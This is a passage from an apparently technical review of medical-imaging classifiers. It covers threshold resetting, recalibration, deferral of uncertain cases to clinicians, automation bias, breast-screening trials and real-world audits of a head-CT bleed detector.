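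By contrast, a new threshold could have fixed much of the edema failure at Stanford. AUROC there was 0.83, which on the same assumption allows a balanced accuracy of about 75%, but the NIH threshold gave about 50%. A hospital should therefore measure AUROC on its local sample first, because a low value means the hospital needs to replace or retrain the classifier.

The rule for choosing the threshold matters as well. Rahman and colleagues maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which treats a missed case of glaucoma as no worse than a false alarm. A hospital that wants to avoid missed disease can set a target sensitivity instead. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) does this for breast tissue. It chooses the threshold that gives 90% sensitivity on a random sample of local slides and measures performance on the rest.

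Some methods reset the threshold without labels, for example by flagging the same share of cases as at the source. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested this on tissue images from a new scanner, using networks that identify dividing cells. Dividing cells made up 32% to 45% of the cells from the source scanners. The table gives one network's F1 scores, first with the new scanner's own mix of cells and then after resampling.

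| How the threshold was chosen | Original mix | 20% dividing cells | 60% dividing cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from the source | 0.725 | 0.609 | 0.784 |
| Same share flagged as at the source | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.770 |
| Using labels from the new scanner | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.842 |

With the original share of dividing cells, the method without labels did almost as well as the threshold set with labels. When that share changed, the method without labels did worse than leaving the threshold alone. A second network showed the same pattern. A hospital without labels would not know whether its share of dividing cells had changed.

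### What recalibration repairs and how many labels it takes

In the endoscopy study, the researchers recalibrated the networks by temperature scaling, using 30% of the shifted images, about 1,770. This reduced calibration error from 0.172 to 0.039 on average over 20 random samples. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced it to 0.025 but varied more between samples. AUROC stayed at 0.72 with both methods.

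The fitted temperature was about 3, which lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.73. A hospital that deferred every prediction with confidence below 0.75 would now defer that case. But the ranking of cases by confidence stays the same, so a missed abnormality with higher confidence than most correct answers still ranks above them.

Far fewer labels can be enough. In *MedJev* (2026), which studied predictions from clinical data rather than images, Platt scaling with 50 labelled patients reduced the calibration error for in-hospital death from 0.286 to about 0.03, again without changing AUROC. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, which helps explain why so few labels were enough. Whether 50 would be enough for an imaging classifier probably depends on how common the disease is, since a sample that small might contain only one or two patients who have it.

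Guaranteeing a low error rate takes more. In the study that requires 52 answers without an error, a single error among 60 answers lowers the limit to 92.9%, and the rule fails the test. Only cases that the classifier answers count towards the 52. At the 11.5% coverage measured on smartphone images, a hospital would have to label about 450 images to get 52 answers. With 7% of those answers wrong, the rule would be very unlikely to pass, and labelling more images would only confirm that its accuracy is below 95%.

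Developers can need fewer labels if they use a tighter statistical bound. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) set new limits for a program that outlines 12 organs, so that it would miss no more than a chosen share of each organ. With 25 local scans, the tighter bound gave informative limits for six organs, and a looser bound did so for only two. The study proposes using the program for the six organs and leaving the others to manual review. It covers one model and one pair of sites, and describes its results as illustrative.

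None of these repairs makes confidence better at separating errors from correct answers, which is what the smartphone classifier needed. A hospital would have to use local labels to improve the confidence score itself. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compares ways of using those labels for models that answer questions about medical images. One option uses all of them to certify a limit for the existing score. Another uses half to train a new score and the other half to certify its limit, which leaves half as many cases for the guarantee.

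The labels for the thyroid rule would also be hard to get. The rule produced six "no biopsy" suggestions in 614 images. At that rate, a hospital would need about 5,300 images to collect 52 of them, unless new limits produced more. It would then have to find out whether those nodules were benign, even though the suggestion was to skip the biopsy that would show it.

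## Studies of clinicians working with a classifier that can defer

Patients whose cases a classifier defers still need a diagnosis, and clinicians make mistakes too. The error rate of the classifier and the clinician together is

error of the pair = coverage × selective error + (1 − coverage) × clinician's error rate on deferred cases.

Suppose a clinician working alone makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases. A classifier then takes over 700 of the cases and gets 2% of them wrong (its selective error). It defers the other 300, which are harder than average, and the clinician gets 10% of those wrong. Together they make 14 + 30 = 44 errors. If the selective error rises to 8% at a new hospital and nothing else changes, they make 56 + 30 = 86 errors, more than the clinician makes alone.

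| | Errors in the 700 kept cases | Errors in the 300 deferred cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Pair at the source hospital | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Pair at the new hospital | 56 | 30 | 86 |

The clinician alone gets 30 of the 700 kept cases wrong, so the pair beats the clinician only while the classifier's error rate on those cases (the selective error) stays below 4.3%. At the new hospital, the pair does worse than the clinician would have done alone, and 56 of its 86 errors are in cases that no clinician reads.

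Testing a classifier alone measures its coverage and selective error, but not the clinician's error rate on deferred cases. That rate may change once clinicians know the classifier has deferred. If it rose from 10% to 15%, the clinician and classifier together would make 59 errors even at the source hospital, and almost all of the benefit would be gone.

### Learning where the clinician errs

Chow's rule does not account for the accuracy of the person who receives a deferred case. Suppose a classifier has an 85% chance of being right about one X-ray and a radiologist has a 95% chance. For a second X-ray, the classifier has a 60% chance and the radiologist has a 55% chance. With a deferral cost of 0.2, the classifier keeps the first X-ray and defers the second under Chow's rule, but the expected accuracy would be higher if it deferred the first and kept the second.

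Learned deferral tries to fix this by also modelling when the clinician errs. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, credit Mozannar and Sontag with the first training loss that provably leads to the best rule. The network gets one extra output, "defer", and its outputs add up to 1. Each training image needs a true label and a clinician's reading. The loss for one image is

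−log(output for the true label) − w × log(output for "defer"),

where w is 1 if the clinician read the image correctly and 0 otherwise. With enough data, the outputs that minimise the average loss are proportional to the probability of each label and to the clinician's probability of being right. If an image has a 70% chance of showing disease and the clinician is right about such images 80% of the time, the proportions are 0.7 for "disease", 0.3 for "no disease" and 0.8 for "defer". Dividing by their sum gives 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" is the highest, so the clinician gets the case.

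A learned deferral rule can go wrong at a new hospital because both the images and the clinicians differ. The clinicians there may be better or worse than those whose readings trained the rule, or may make different mistakes.

A hospital cannot retrain a frozen product to add a "defer" output, but two-stage methods leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate deferral rule on its outputs. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, gave such a rule information about the classifier's uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs, this rule matched the F1 score of ordinary learned deferral (0.96) while deferring 36% of patients instead of 69%.

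### Two systems for breast screening

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, is a deferral rule for frozen classifiers. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built it from the classifier's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each past case. CoDoC estimates whether the classifier or the clinician is more accurate at each possible score, and defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician is more accurate. A setting determines how much a gain in sensitivity counts against a loss of specificity. Because few past cases have any one score, CoDoC smooths its estimates over neighbouring scores. With fewer than about 1,000 past cases, this worked better than searching directly for the best upper and lower limits of the deferral range.

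Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used such a pair of limits. Their classifier calls a mammogram normal if its score is below the lower limit and suspicious if above the upper limit, and a radiologist reads everything in between. They set the limits on data from six German screening sites and then applied them unchanged to 82,851 examinations from two other sites.

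| Sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians | Classifier alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC, Britain (two readers, with arbitration) | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| CoDoC, new American centre (one reader) | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 56.9% / 87.5% |
| Leibig, two new German sites (one reader) | 87.2% / 93.4% | 84.6% / 91.3% | 89.8% / 94.3% |

In all three settings the classifier alone was less accurate than the clinicians, but the classifier and clinicians together did better than either alone, which is possible because they make different mistakes. In Britain, working together required 0.7 readings per examination instead of 2.1. At the new German sites, the classifier would have cleared 63% of examinations as normal without a radiologist.

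The sensitivities are not comparable between countries because the studies counted different cancers. The British figures include every cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months, even those that screening missed. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers found by screening, so their results leave out any cancer that both radiologists and the classifier missed. Their data cannot show how often the classifier would clear a woman whose cancer was diagnosed between screening rounds.

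Dvijotham and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which one reader saw only about 15% of the British examinations and the classifier decided the rest. They describe it as more accurate than double reading. Its specificity was slightly higher (96.5%), but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower (64.4%), which would mean about 13 more missed cancers among the 414 in the test.

The two studies tested different things at new sites. Leibig and colleagues kept their limits fixed, so they tested whether a deferral rule would work after being transferred, and it did. But the new sites belonged to the same national programme, and the evaluation left out images from less common makes of scanner. The American centre was a bigger change for CoDoC because it screened women every year instead of every three, and its readers could also consult three-dimensional images. The classifier lost accuracy there,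 and Dvijotham and colleagues refitted the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer. They report that even 40 local cases were enough for the classifier and reader together to outperform either alone. That is encouraging for a hospital with some labels of its own, but it does not show that the British rule would have worked unchanged.

CoDoC did not always help when Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using readings from three centres in Dhaka. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points at similar sensitivity for three programs, but did not improve on the two most accurate ones. To find out whether a better rule would have helped, the researchers fitted up to ten separate deferral ranges directly on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, CoDoC hardly improved on those two programs. The radiologists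 were so much less accurate than the programs that deferring to them did not help in any range of scores.

Both breast-screening studies used past readings, so no radiologist ever received a deferred case. The researchers took a radiologist's recorded opinion for each case the rule would have deferred and the classifier's answer for the rest, then counted the errors. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer, right or wrong. In the product they describe, radiologists would see a prefilled normal report for each cleared examination, and a warning whenever they had dismissed an examination that the classifier flagged as suspicious. The number of cancers that radiologists and the classifier together missed would then depend on how carefully radiologists checked the prefilled reports.

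A system for grading liver scarring on CT scans has a similar design. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system cut the number of scans a radiologist had to assess by 74% to 92% and did only slightly worse on two outside groups of patients than on its original group. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at recognising early scarring, and deferral depends on such differences.

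### Learned deferral on unfamiliar images

Wundram and Baumgartner tested whether a learned deferral rule works as well on changed images as a simple confidence threshold. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and compared two learned rules with five measures of uncertainty. For each method, they measured balanced accuracy on the images it did not defer. Balanced accuracy should rise as a method defers more images.

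With both learned rules, performance rose at first, then fell once deferral passed about 15% for one rule and 40% for the other. The rules were also hard to control, because a small change in the penalty for deferring greatly changed the share of images deferred. Three of the five uncertainty measures behaved as intended, including the ordinary softmax probability and SWAG. SWAG records how a network's weights vary late in training, draws ten slightly different networks from that range and measures how much their answers differ. Monte Carlo dropout did worst, although averaging over dropout runs had been the best method in the benchmark by Bungert and colleagues.

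One of the learned rules, the two-stage method of Liu and colleagues, mostly deferred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have got them right. This was probably because the network recognised only 44% of glaucoma images, and these were so rare that deferring anything resembling glaucoma avoided errors in training with few deferrals. Although the rule sent many glaucoma patients to a doctor, balanced accuracy on the remaining images fell, which suggests that the glaucoma patients who were not deferred were mostly silent failures, classified as healthy. A rule of this kind would also defer far more patients at a hospital where glaucoma was more common.

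Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added noise. Blur made little difference. With noise, the rule that had learned the shortcut did worse the more it deferred, because it deferred images that the classifier had classified correctly. Lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes made the other learned rule defer fewer images. SWAG and a Bayesian network still worked as intended, but the Bayesian network's uncertainty values were too small and too close together to set a practical limit.

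The researchers also tried photographs from a camera that had supplied no training images. None of the networks classified these acceptably, so the researchers did not test deferral on them. Their evidence that uncertainty measures are more robust therefore comes from artificial blur and noise, not from the one real change of equipment they tried.

The comparison is also limited because the losses in this study set a fixed penalty for deferral and do not use any clinician's readings. If a constant replaces w in the loss above, the trained rule defers whenever the highest class probability is below that constant, which is Chow's rule. The study therefore compares ways of recognising cases the classifier is unsure about, and cannot show whether modelling the clinician helps.

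### Optional guidance and fairness

A deferral rule usually either lets the classifier answer or passes the X-ray to a radiologist. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option, which is to give the radiologist the classifier's prediction along with the X-ray. The data were 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Because different radiologists had read different X-rays, Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into one average radiologist.

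| Accuracy over 14 findings | |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| Classifier alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologist with the classifier's prediction | 92.3% |
| Learned deferral, two options | 92.0% |
| Learned deferral, three options | 97.5% |

Ordinary learned deferral brought no improvement here. The version with three options did far better while deferring 38% of cases, but a rule that received only the name of the finding, such as "fracture", also reached 97.5%. That rule must have assigned each finding to whichever reader was best at it. This can be useful, but it cannot identify the individual patients the classifier gets wrong. The size of the gain is also surprising, because radiologists with guidance were on average only 0.3 points better than the classifier. They would have to be much better than both alternatives on some findings and much worse on others.

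On two larger collections, Sun and colleagues also found higher accuracy with three options than with two (98.8% against 95.0%, and 96.9% against 95.3%). Neither collection contains AI-assisted readings, so the researchers simulated those readings.

Because abstention can widen the gaps between patient groups, some researchers build fairness into the deferral rule. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* presents PecMan, a system that trains a separate classifier for each patient group, such as men and women, on shared features. For each image, a gating network selects which classifiers to use and determines whether to consult a clinician, and a final network combines the answers. PecMan requires a patient's group only during training. On skin images, with the classifiers handling half the cases, it sent 35% of all cases to the classifier for the patient's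 own sex and 15% to the other one. These mismatches did little harm because each classifier also worked adequately for the other sex.

The researchers averaged AUROC over all levels of coverage. On skin images, PecMan scored 97.6%, compared with 95.9% for the best method designed only for fairness and 94.6% for the best one designed only for cooperation with clinicians. With a penalty for differences between groups, the scores were 97.2%, 95.6% and 94.4%. PecMan also scored highest on mammograms and on two chest X-ray collections.

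The clinicians in these tests were simulated. For skin images, a program took the true diagnosis and changed it at random 2% of the time, so the simulated clinician was as accurate on hard images as on easy ones. In the example of 1,000 cases, a clinician whose errors were equally likely on any case would get 6% of the deferred cases wrong instead of 10%, and the clinician and classifier together would make 32 errors instead of 44. Simulating clinicians this way therefore probably makes deferral look better than it is. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they call the simulation a simplification.

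### Readers who see a wrong suggestion

In many hospitals a clinician also sees the cases that the classifier answers and can overrule it. At the new hospital in the example, the clinician would have to catch 26 of the 56 confident errors (46%) to bring the total down to 60, the number of errors a clinician working alone would make. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, makes this harder.

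In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked some harmless variations in the arteries. The table gives the results by the readers' experience. The mammography figures come from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

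| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience protected readers from wrong suggestions completely in the aneurysm study and only partly in the mammography study. The aneurysm result is based on 30 ratings per group, so it does not establish that experts are immune. In the mammography study, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

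The mammography figures probably overstate the harm. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

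The error most relevant to silent failures is a false all-clear. In an eye-tracking experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. So they missed cancers partly because they searched less, and not only because they deferred to the AI about cancers they had seen.

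A general warning may not stop clinicians from following a classifier's wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes the opposite error, "algorithmic aversion", in which readers reject a program's advice. Such readers would catch more of the classifier's errors but also overturn more of its right answers.

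### Readers who know that the classifier deferred

Replayed readings can estimate the pair's error only if clinicians read a deferred case exactly as they would have without AI. Two experiments tested this assumption with clinicians reading cases live and got different results.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 members of the public whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A classifier had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the researchers told participants so for only half. They also showed participants the classifier's prediction for half of the photographs. They chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about exactly 50%.

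| Accuracy | |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| Told only that the classifier had deferred | 61.9% |
| All photographs with the prediction shown | 57.8% |
| All photographs without it | 60.2% |

Knowing that the classifier had deferred helped participants, perhaps because they looked harder at a photograph they expected to be difficult. Seeing its prediction did harm, raising accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right but lowering it by 8.7 when it was wrong. This happened because people and the classifier struggled with the same photographs. Without seeing any prediction, participants were right about 66% of the photographs that the classifier had right and only 51% of those it had wrong. They were therefore least sure of themselves, and easiest to sway, where the classifier was mistaken. PecMan's simulated clinicians don't have this weakness because their errors are random.

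Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every task, and the closest study of clinicians found a different one. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 American clinicians online descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray and test results. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), several of these or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you", but still showed its predictions for the other conditions.

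The results below are for conditions on which the system would defer.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments that followed wrong predictions, but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians left about as many patients untreated after a deferral as after a wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the conditions with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily. Neither explanation could apply to the experiment with wildlife photographs, which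 involved only one question. This may be why deferral helped there but increased missed treatments among the clinicians.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with AI might prevent much of this rise, though the comparison was exploratory and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

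The overall fall in accuracy after deferral, from 62% to 55%, was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the worse results. The experiment also gave deferral an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real rule could do. About 11% of the predictions they withheld were right. A clinician working with a real rule would undertreat after some deferrals and also follow confident errors in other cases.

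None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure loss of skill. The wildlife and respiratory-failure tasks took about 20 to 30 minutes. If a classifier handled most ordinary cases for years, clinicians would get less practice at them, and their error rate on deferred cases could slowly rise. The formula would then give a worse result even if the classifier never changed.

### Clinicians, deferral and a new hospital together

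When a clinician supervises a classifier at a new hospital, their combined error depends on how the classifier, the deferral rule and the clinician all perform there. The studies have tested different combinations of these three.

| | Who read the deferred cases | Deferral rule | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvijotham and colleagues | Radiologists, past readings | Learned from scores | Yes, with the rule refitted |
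| Leibig and colleagues | Radiologists, past readings | Two fixed limits | Yes, in the same programme |
| Wundram and Baumgartner | Nobody | Learned, or an uncertainty limit | New camera, but the classifiers failed |
| Sun and colleagues | Radiologists, past readings, pooled | Learned | No |
| PecMan | Simulated clinicians | Learned | No |
| Bondi and colleagues | Members of the public, live | Two fixed limits | No |
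| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians, live | Based on the true diagnoses | No |

No study in the table combines live clinicians, a deferral rule that has to work without the true diagnosis, and a new hospital. This combination is the least tested part of the case for deferral. The separate results cannot simply be added up, because a rule that defers twice as many cases at a new hospital, as the thyroid rule did, also changes how often clinicians see the deferral message and how seriously they take it.

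A study of clinicians working with a deferring classifier at a new hospital would have to fix the deferral rule in advance, let the clinicians work with it, and obtain independent diagnoses for the deferred cases and a random sample of those the classifier kept. This is probably easiest in breast screening, because many programmes already have two radiologists read each examination, and cancers diagnosed later show what both radiologists missed.

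## Observation of classifiers in clinical use

Breast-screening programmes have come closest to such a study. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with a commercial program. According to Lund University, the program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

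*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after screening has found nothing. Some were invisible at screening, and the program and the radiologists missed the others. The table combines figures from HealthDay (2026), Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

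| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rates correspond to roughly 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. These results showed that screening with the program was not appreciably worse, but the difference of 11 women could be due to chance. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists did 44% less reading.

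This is the best evidence so far that a classifier can improve care in ordinary use. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test what happens when nobody reads a case. A Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues simulated a bolder arrangement on 30,724 past examinations. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that it would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Norway normally uses two readers, so a 70% cut leaves an average of 0.6 readings per examination. At least 40% of women would therefore have no human reader to notice a cancer that the program missed.

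### Other readers, machines and software versions

Like MASAI, studies in Germany and Denmark found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German study. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that this study included 463,094 women and that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same share of women for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study randomised women, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

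A hospital elsewhere may not get the Swedish result, partly because its readers have different habits. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an interim analysis of MASAI, Swedish radiologists working without AI recalled 2.0% of women. Five British screening services recalled 4.0%. A program that helps cautious readers avoid false alarms might do little for readers who already raise few, but it could help those readers more with missed cancers.

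The software also changes, so a hospital that buys Transpara today does not get the version tested in the MASAI trial. MASAI used version 1.7 and sent mammograms with the top score of 10 to two radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that this version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 93.5% for version 2.1. Under the MASAI rule, only one radiologist would read about 13% of these cancers with the old version and 6.5% with the new one. The update looks like an improvement, although the two versions gave a 10 to about the same share of interval cancers (45.0% and 44.5%).

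Hospitals also use different mammography machines. Most studies of AI in screening have tested one program at one site with one machine, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) went beyond such conditions in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, running Google's mammography program at 12 London sites. It scored 9,266 women's mammograms without influencing their care. They had set its thresholds on images from about eight years earlier. After two weeks it was flagging far more women for recall than the first human reader, and they raised the thresholds.

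| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Program, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Kelly and colleagues wanted the program's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold achieved this at the first service but not at the second, where the gap was still more than five points. The program ranked the old and new images equally well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both. This resembles the edema failure at Stanford, except that the scores had shifted in the opposite direction and caused false alarms instead of missed disease.

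New equipment was probably one cause of the shift. In an earlier part of the study, on 115,973 past examinations, the program recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor. But Kelly and colleagues found that the readers had changed their habits and that the share of women with cancer differed between the two periods, so they could not attribute the whole shift to the machines.

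*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of another program in Aberdeen to check the human readers. Two readers assessed each mammogram as usual. If they cleared a woman whom the program would have recalled, a reviewer looked again. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. The reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Most reviews took 30 seconds or less. The reviewers could usually dismiss a false alarm quickly, often because an earlier mammogram showed the same feature.

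De Vries and colleagues also simulated using the program as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman was healthy. Together with the extra reviews, this would have raised cancer detection by 10.4% and cut reading by up to 31%, with almost no change in recalls.

Earlier work at the same hospital had indicated that changing the mammography machines could affect the program, so the hospital paused these changes during the study. The supplier had also recommended recalibrating the program beforehand, but this was not possible because of limited time and governance rules. The results therefore apply only to the short time that a hospital can go without changing its machines.

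England began a larger trial in November 2026. The researchers plan to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) at 30 sites (The Citizen, same title, 2026). Results from that many sites could show how well thresholds transfer between machines, provided the researchers publish them for each site.

### A brain-haemorrhage detector at Emory

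Hospitals also use classifiers to find emergencies, such as bleeding inside the skull. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) compares a commercial detector's results with radiologists' reports on 48,208 head CT scans from one year. According to the reports, 3,136 scans showed a bleed. The detector flagged 81.5% of these and missed about 580.

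| Type of bleed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Acute | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic | 66.8% |
| Large (over 10 mm) | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| In several compartments of the skull | 93.6% |
| In one compartment | 77.8% |

When the FDA cleared the detector, its sensitivity was 93.6% and its specificity 92.3%. At Emory, its sensitivity was lower but its specificity was higher, at 97.4%, so Chavoshi and colleagues' description of the performance as worse is true only of sensitivity. Lower scores with a fixed threshold would produce both changes. Determining whether the detector also ranked scans less well would require an AUROC or results at several thresholds.

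Case mix could also explain much of the gap. At the rates in the table, sensitivity would be about 86% at a hospital where half the bleeds were small, and it would reach 93.6% only if no more than about one bleed in nine was small. The clearance figure may have been accurate for the scans in that test but too high for a hospital with many small or old bleeds.

The weak points may differ between products. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that the detector Viz.ai ICH had a similar overall sensitivity of 85% on 4,203 scans. But it detected only 44% of bleeds in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, compared with 96.0% for the detector at Emory. The 44% may rest on few cases, since the scans contained fewer than 400 bleeds of all types. If the difference is real, radiologists whose hospital changes supplier would have to look for different mistakes.

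A sensitive detector doesn't guarantee better care. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested a product from Aidoc on nearly 10,000 head scans in 2021. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, radiologists were no more accurate with it and did not report bleeds any faster.

### What labels from reports can distort

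Chavoshi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract labels for the Emory scans from the radiologists' reports, without having all the scans reread. On 100 reports that senior radiologists had labelled, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97%. Even a few false labels matter a great deal because bleeds are uncommon.

If GPT-4o had wrongly labelled 3% of the scans without a bleed, about 1,400 of the 3,136 labelled bleeds would be false. The detector could then have reached 81.5% sensitivity only by flagging most of these false bleeds too, which is hardly plausible, so the real rate of false labels must have been lower. But even a rate of 0.5% would make about 230 of the bleeds false. The detector would correctly leave nearly all of those scans unflagged, and each unflagged scan would count as a miss. Its sensitivity for real bleeds would then be about 88%, not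 81.5%.

Other features of the method raise the figure. A bleed that both the radiologist and the detector missed counts as a correct negative. Chavoshi and colleagues left out scans on which the radiologist was uncertain, and these probably included some of the hardest bleeds. If radiologists saw the detector's flags before writing their reports, they would have been more likely to report the bleeds it found.

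The 580 misses are partly reassuring for oversight, because a radiologist read every scan and reported these bleeds. The count can't include bleeds that both the classifier and the radiologist missed. An audit would find those only by having someone reread a random sample of scans that both had called clear.

### Watching the images

A hospital can start monitoring a classifier before any diagnosis arrives, by checking whether the images still resemble the ones it tested the classifier on. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, built a set of such checks using X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. Their software standardises the brightness, removes written annotations, crops empty borders, scores image quality and marks unsuitable X-rays for a person to review.

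The quality score caught 34.0% of poor images and wrongly flagged 3.3% of good ones. Among 1,000 X-rays, 50 of them poor, it would catch 17 poor images, miss 33 and flag about 31 good ones. Almost all the misses were images with scratches or missing pixels, which the score was not designed to detect. When Selby and colleagues left those out, it caught every remaining poor image, including blurred and low-contrast ones.

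Selby and colleagues also found that a hospital can't rely on the text stored with an image. The field they examined recorded the direction of the X-ray for only 56.5% of images, and in 2.9% of those, relying on it would have meant treating a side view as a frontal one. They built the software to clean datasets before training, so its value as a live monitor is untested. It took about 17 seconds per image on 100 processors, which might be too slow for an emergency department.

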